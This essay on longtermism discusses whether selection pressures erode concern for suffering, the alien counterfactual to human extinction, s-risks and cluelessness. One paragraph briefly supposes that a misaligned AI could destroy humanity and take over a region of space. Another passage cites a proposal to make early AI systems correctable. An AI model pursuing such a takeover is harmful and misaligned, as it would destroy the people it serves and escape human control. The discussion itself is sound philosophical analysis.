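Progress on slavery, civil rights and the status of women is a reason for optimism, but Forethought considers it a weak one. We judge the past by modern values, so history naturally looks like progress towards them. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, and might not survive in an economy that no longer needs human labour. And the groups that made the most progress could protest, strike and organise, which farmed animals can't do. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, but by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year. Digital minds could be even worse off, because their designers could ensure that they never complain.

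Factory farming is strong evidence that a society can gain knowledge and wealth while causing more suffering to beings that can't object. It is weaker evidence for Buhler's mechanism, because factory farming can happen without competition removing anyone's concern for suffering. Many people who dislike cruelty to animals still buy cheap meat.

Superintelligent advisers could help people think far more deeply about ethics, but Forethought doubts that this would lead most of them to the same view. People who start with different values and reflect in different ways could end up further apart. Many might not want to act on the conclusions, just as politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments in the essay, including those for moral trade, raised his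 estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and closer analysis then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent. These figures cover everything that could make the future good, so they don't measure how much our successors will care about suffering.

Wealth could make precautions affordable even for people who care only a little. So far, however, the very rich have not been generous in proportion to their wealth. Forethought calculates that the world's billionaires, with about $16 trillion between them, would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return.

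Forethought also describes a form of selection that might favour altruists. People who care impartially about others have more reason to save and invest, because they can help more people later, and they may have more children. Their share of wealth and population could grow over time, but this would come too late if people soon made irreversible decisions. This kind of selection also favours patience rather than concern for suffering, and positive utilitarians would have just as much reason to save.

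## What would follow for longtermist priorities?

If the selection is strong, whoever ends up with most of space will care little about suffering. Buhler concludes that preventing human extinction would then matter less than many longtermists believe, because any aliens who settled our region of space instead of us would probably have much the same values as our descendants. He also concludes that preventing s-risks would matter more, because later agents would neglect it.

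### If others would settle space instead

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018) that the universe might not stay empty if humanity died out. Some animals would probably survive, and their descendants might build a technological civilization in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth has left. Aliens might also reach our region of space. The alien counterfactual is what another civilization would do with that region. The value of preventing extinction depends on how this compares with what our descendants would do.

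Let *H* be the value of settlement by our descendants, *A* the value of settlement by others, and *p* the chance that others would settle the region if we didn't. In the simplified version that Brauner and Grosse-Holz use, preventing extinction is worth

*H* − *pA*.

They expect *A* to be worse than *H*. What we would want after ideal reflection may depend on human culture or the structure of the human brain, so our descendants are more likely than the others to want it too. The difference matters most to pessimists, who think that settlement by our descendants would do more harm than good. If *H* is −1, *A* is −3 and *p* is a half, preventing extinction is worth 0.5, so even a pessimist should favour it. Optimists have more reason to prevent extinction if the others would do harm, and less if the others would merely do less good. Using rough guesses, Brauner and Grosse-Holz concluded that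 pessimists should become considerably less negative about preventing extinction and optimists moderately less positive.

Buhler accepts that our descendants would probably have better values than aliens in small futures, where nobody expands very much. In the largest futures, he argues, competition would have pushed both towards the values that favour expansion, and neither would care much about suffering. If *A* then equals *H*, preventing extinction is worth

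(1 − *p*)*H*.

Only a tenth of the original value is left when *p* is 0.9, compared with nine tenths when *p* is 0.1. Buhler's first conclusion therefore holds only if other civilizations are likely as well as similar to ours.

The formula also implies, though Buhler doesn't discuss this, that pessimists should favour survival only if settlement by others would be more than 1/*p* times as bad as settlement by our descendants. This condition can't be met if the two would be equally bad. Strong convergence thus removes most of the optimists' reason to prevent extinction. It also removes any reason for pessimists to prevent extinction on the grounds that aliens might otherwise settle space.

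There would still be other reasons to work against extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that most of this work also prevents smaller catastrophes, after which the survivors might have worse values or race recklessly to build AI. They guess that preventing these catastrophes is worth about half as much in the long run as preventing extinction itself. This benefit doesn't depend on aliens, though the effect on survivors' values would matter less if competition were going to reshape everyone's values anyway.

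Buhler's reply depends on two conditions. The first is that sentience is common among civilizations, so that expansionist aliens are about as likely as expansionist humans to value things like pleasure. He isn't sure of this, and grants that our descendants may be somewhat more likely to spread happiness than the average alien civilization. The second condition, which he fully endorses, is that we are impartial and don't value something more just because humans brought it about.

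But impartiality doesn't settle his disagreement with Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Someone can value friendship and music wherever they occur and still prefer human settlers, because aliens may be less likely to create them.

Aliens might also arrive late. Buhler notes that if our descendants would do more good than harm, waiting for someone else to do the same would lose some of that good, and the amount depends on the length of the delay. If the delay is a billion years, a civilization that would otherwise have lasted a trillion years loses only a thousandth of its time, but more galaxies will have moved out of reach, and that loss could be larger. A pessimist, who expects such a civilization to do more harm than good, would consider the delay a benefit.

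Finally, Buhler makes an exception for some misaligned AI. Such an AI might destroy humanity and then take over the region. It could stop new civilizations from arising, or block aliens and force them to compromise. Aliens would then not replace what we had lost. His argument therefore applies more clearly to nuclear war and pandemics than to AI.

### Would competition make civilizations alike?

CMD, commenting on Buhler's post, set out the first conclusion as an argument in four steps:

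1. If humans fail to take control of their region, another expansionist civilization will probably take it.
2. If humans do take control, they will have become expansionist.
3. If humans become expansionist, their values probably won't differ much from those of the civilization that would have replaced them.
4. So it makes little moral difference whether humans take control.

CMD granted the first two steps but rejected the third, which requires selection to be one of the main influences on a civilization's values. CMD doubted this for lack of evidence. The third step also requires selection to lead civilizations that started with very different values to nearly the same values. CMD thought this unlikely even if selection was strong, because biological and cultural evolution both produce surprisingly varied results under strong and fairly uniform pressure, and artificial optimization seems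 to do so too.

Charlie Guthmann replied that Buhler is predicting only one trait. Guthmann couldn't tell from a picture of a rainforest which animals live there, but could say with much more confidence that they are selfish. Some traits also vary less with circumstances than others.

Guthmann's reply is a good defence of the claim that expansionist civilizations would tend not to care about suffering, but a weaker defence of the third step, which concerns everything that matters morally. Two civilizations could be equally indifferent to suffering while one fills its galaxies with happy minds and the other with unconscious machines. The reply therefore supports Buhler's conclusion about s-risks better than his conclusion about extinction.

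Guthmann also proposed a weaker third step, which CMD accepted. Human values need not resemble those of the civilization that would replace us, as long as they are about as good as the average expansionist civilization's. The example uses humans and two alien species from the video game *StarCraft*, the zerg and the protoss. The winner takes everything. The outcome is worth 1 if the zerg win, 2 if humans win and 3 if the protoss win. If humans drop out and the two alien species are equally likely to win, the expected value is

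½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2,

the same as if humans had won. Human values are certain to differ from the winner's, yet a utilitarian has no reason to prefer a human victory.

The result depends entirely on the human outcome equalling the average of the alternatives. If a human victory is worth 2.5, extinction loses 0.5, a fifth of that value. If it is worth 1.5, extinction gains 0.5. The average also depends on the odds. If the protoss have a three in four chance of beating the zerg, the average is 2.5, compared with 2 for a human victory. If there is an even chance that no aliens come, the average falls from 2 to 1, and extinction loses half the value. Weakening the third step in this way makes it easier to believe, but leaves it unsupported unless there is some reason to think that humans are average.

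### How much would other civilizations replace?

Riché (2025), in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, split the question into two hypotheses, which correspond to *p* and *A* in the formula above. According to the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, we should make decisions as if other civilizations would eventually take most of the resources that ours would have taken. According to the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, they would do about as much good with each unit of resources as ours would. If both hold, whether humanity settles space matters much less than how well it would do so.

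Experts disagree widely about the first hypothesis. The opening post of the series, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, quotes a 2023 exchange between MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord. MacAskill thought it reasonable to assign a 90 per cent chance to another technological species evolving on Earth, and the same chance to aliens settling the systems we would have settled. If these chances are independent, and the new species would also settle space, there is a 99 per cent chance that someone would replace us. Ord thought it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we could ever affect.

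Riché estimates that other civilizations would recover at least 84 per cent of the resources that humanity failed to take, but this figure assumes evidential decision theory. Under that theory, you judge an action partly by what you can infer from it about the choices of others who think as you do, including any exact copies of you elsewhere in the universe. More of these copies would exist where civilizations are common, so a choice they all make would have most of its effects in crowded regions. Causal decision theory counts only what your own action causes. Riché calculates that preventing extinction has at least 84 per cent less effect under the evidential theory than under the causal one, so the case for giving it lower priority depends partly on an unsettled dispute about rational choice.

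For the second hypothesis, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* begins by supposing that we know nothing about how human ancestry affects a civilization's value, in which case we should treat ours as average. The post adds that evolution may allow only a narrow range of species to become space-faring at all, which would make them alike before any race for space began. It also says the hypothesis could fail if we know of some way our civilization will be unusual, or if we care only about our own precise values, which few aliens share, and succeed in building AI that promotes them. People alive now also have some influence over their descendants but almost none over aliens.

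If both hypotheses held, longtermists would have to judge work on AI differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 40 per cent chance that a civilization with good values settles space from Earth, a 40 per cent chance that a misaligned AI does, and a 20 per cent chance that nobody does. Work to prevent pandemics might change these to 45, 45 and 10. Settlement by a civilization with good values becomes more likely, but if anyone settles space from Earth, the chance that they have good values is still one half. If researchers instead make misaligned AI less likely to expand, the original figures change to 40, 20 and 40. Settlement by a civilization with good values is no more likely than before, but if anyone settles space from Earth, the chance that they have good values rises to two thirds. On Riché's view the second project does more good, because other civilizations would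 use whatever Earth left empty. The post suggests giving early AI systems a preference against settling space, which people could remove once they could reliably correct the systems.

### Doubts about survival itself

Anthony DiGiovanni, whose 2021 essay the same post quotes, reached a similar priority without assuming that selection is strong. He thought arguments about whether humans are better than aliens were unlikely to be robust, because we know of only one species that might settle space. People have extended moral concern from their tribes to other humans and partly to animals, which counts in humanity's favour, but they have also practised factory farming and genocide and show a degree of planned aggression unusual among primates. Brian Tomasik, also quoted there, added that humans may be more compassionate than most aliens, but human-like minds might suffer more in ways we recognise.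 DiGiovanni concluded that this uncertainty arguably favours improving the lives that will exist over changing the probability of extinction in either direction.

In an essay for the Sentience Institute, Jacy Anthis challenges the assumption that human survival and expansion would be highly positive. The priority of preventing extinction depends on this assumption. He distinguishes population risks, which affect how many individuals will exist, from quality risks, which affect how good or bad their lives will be. The less confident longtermists are that expansion would be good, the more of their resources they should move from population risks to quality risks.

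Buhler's argument adds to these doubts even if there are no aliens. If our descendants stop caring about suffering, their own settlement of space becomes less valuable, so *H* falls whatever *p* and *A* are. The argument also undermines one of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's reasons for favouring survival, that our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. They gave a one in five chance that there is something out there worth helping, and assumed that our descendants would then devote a quarter of their altruistic resources to relieving that suffering. On these and other figures, which they call wild guesses, humanity would relieve about twice as much suffering as it deliberately created. Descendants who were indifferent to suffering would devote nothing to relieving it, and with any share below about an eighth, and nothing else changed, humanity would deliberately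 create more suffering than it relieved.

None of this is a reason to make extinction more likely. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) thinks settling space will probably increase total suffering, but he recommends that people who want to reduce suffering compromise with the many who want humanity to survive and spread, letting them pursue that goal in exchange for stronger safeguards. He generally encourages people to make a future in space more humane if it happens, rather than to ensure it happens.

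### Will later agents prevent s-risks?

Buhler's second conclusion, which he calls "pretty obvious", is that longtermists alive today have a comparative advantage in preventing s-risks. If competition favours agents who love pleasure and ignore suffering, we can to some extent count on them to create happiness, but not to prevent s-risks. Few people work on s-risks even now, and in the far future there may be fewer still. The conclusion would hold even if there were no aliens and our own descendants were the only settlers.

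In a comment on Buhler's post, Riché objected that the same selection might make s-risks less likely. If agents who care about suffering control fewer resources, fewer conflicts should cause suffering, partly because a threat to create it works only against someone who minds it. Selection could thus make s-risks both more neglected and less likely, and the two effects might cancel out.

Buhler agreed that this was relevant and said the answer depends on the form of the curse and the kind of s-risk. Besides conflict, he considered near misses, such as a botched attempt to create happy minds, and incidental suffering, which is a by-product of other activities. He restricted his reply to late s-risks, those far enough in the future for selection to have had time to work.

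| Form of the curse | Late s-risks from conflict | Late s-risks from near misses and by-products | Neglect of late s-risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme: agents value suffering | More likely | More likely | Greater |
| Strong: agents are roughly indifferent to it | Less likely | No similar reduction | Greater |
| Weak: agents care, but much less than people do now | Unclear | No similar reduction | Greater |

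Riché's objection works best against the strong form, and even then only for conflict. Whether it cancels the effect of neglect depends on how much of the danger comes from conflict. Suppose that later agents would prevent 80 per cent of the suffering that s-risks would otherwise cause if there were no selection, and none of it under strong selection. Strong selection would then leave us five times as much to prevent. To fully offset this increase, it would have to remove four fifths of the original danger. If only half of that danger comes from conflict, ending all such conflict would not be enough.

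A harder problem for Buhler is whether anything we do now would last. He says longtermists should reduce s-risks "in long-lasting ways", but if competition removes concern for suffering, it may also remove the safeguards that concerned people leave behind. Competition would put the same pressure on a law that slows expansion as on the values of the people who passed it. Buhler gives a more promising example, in which researchers develop effective safeguards against near misses so that AI systems focused on creating happiness wouldn't have to give up much happiness to develop their own. Such systems, like the positive utilitarians, might keep a safeguard that required almost no sacrifice. So the stronger the selection, the more longtermists should favour safeguards that require little sacrifice to keep over attempts to persuade later generations to make sacrifices.

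Neglect also isn't enough to make s-risks the top priority. Buhler doubts that any longtermist considers work on them so unimportant or hopeless that its growing neglect would make no difference. Growing neglect is a reason to do more of this work than before, but it doesn't show that the work would achieve more than other work. Wide support matters too. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, suggested asking whether any work to improve the future has as much moral support as preventing extinction. Safeguards against accidental suffering might have that much support, because people who disagree about the value of settling space can all want them.

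### Buhler's later doubts

Buhler has since become more sceptical of conclusions like his first one. In late 2024 he posted *The ‘Dog vs Cat’ cluelessness dilemma (and whether it makes sense)*, about whether we could know the overall effects of putting a large share of the world's resources into helping dogs or cats. In a Forum comment he applied the same doubt to the alien counterfactual. He still counted selection against concern for suffering as one consideration, but thought there might be many others he had missed or would never be aware of. He was "clueless" about whether another civilization would do better or worse than ours.

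By this he meant that he had no precise probability, not that the chances were even. Suppose that settlement by our descendants would be either one unit better or one unit worse than settlement by aliens, and that the probability that it would be better could reasonably be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. The expected difference is then between −0.6 and 0.6. A new argument that raised both ends of the probability range by ten points would change the expected difference to between −0.4 and 0.8, so we still couldn't tell whether human survival is better.

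This undercuts the step, in Guthmann's example and in Riché's starting assumption, from not knowing how humans compare with the average civilization to treating them as average. It also affects Buhler's second conclusion, since work on s-risks has effects that nobody can foresee too. But he allowed that some arguments might hold despite our ignorance, and gave unavoidable selection effects as an example. His claim about suffering might qualify if the selection turned out to be unavoidable and not merely likely.

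Buhler developed his doubts in a series of posts called *On Cluelessness*. In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* (2025), he suggested that beliefs about how to improve the long-run future depend decisively on judgement calls, meaning intuitions that the evidence neither clearly supports nor undermines. The belief that human survival is good for the universe as a whole seems to be one of them.

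*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* objects that such doubts go too far if they leave us unable to decide even whether it is better to be alive and learn more. Survival would at least let wiser people decide later whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz judged this benefit small, because only people with fairly good values would decide against settling space for moral reasons, and those people would probably have settled it fairly well anyway. If Buhler is right about selection, the benefit is even smaller, because the people most willing to decide against settlement would be the first to lose influence.
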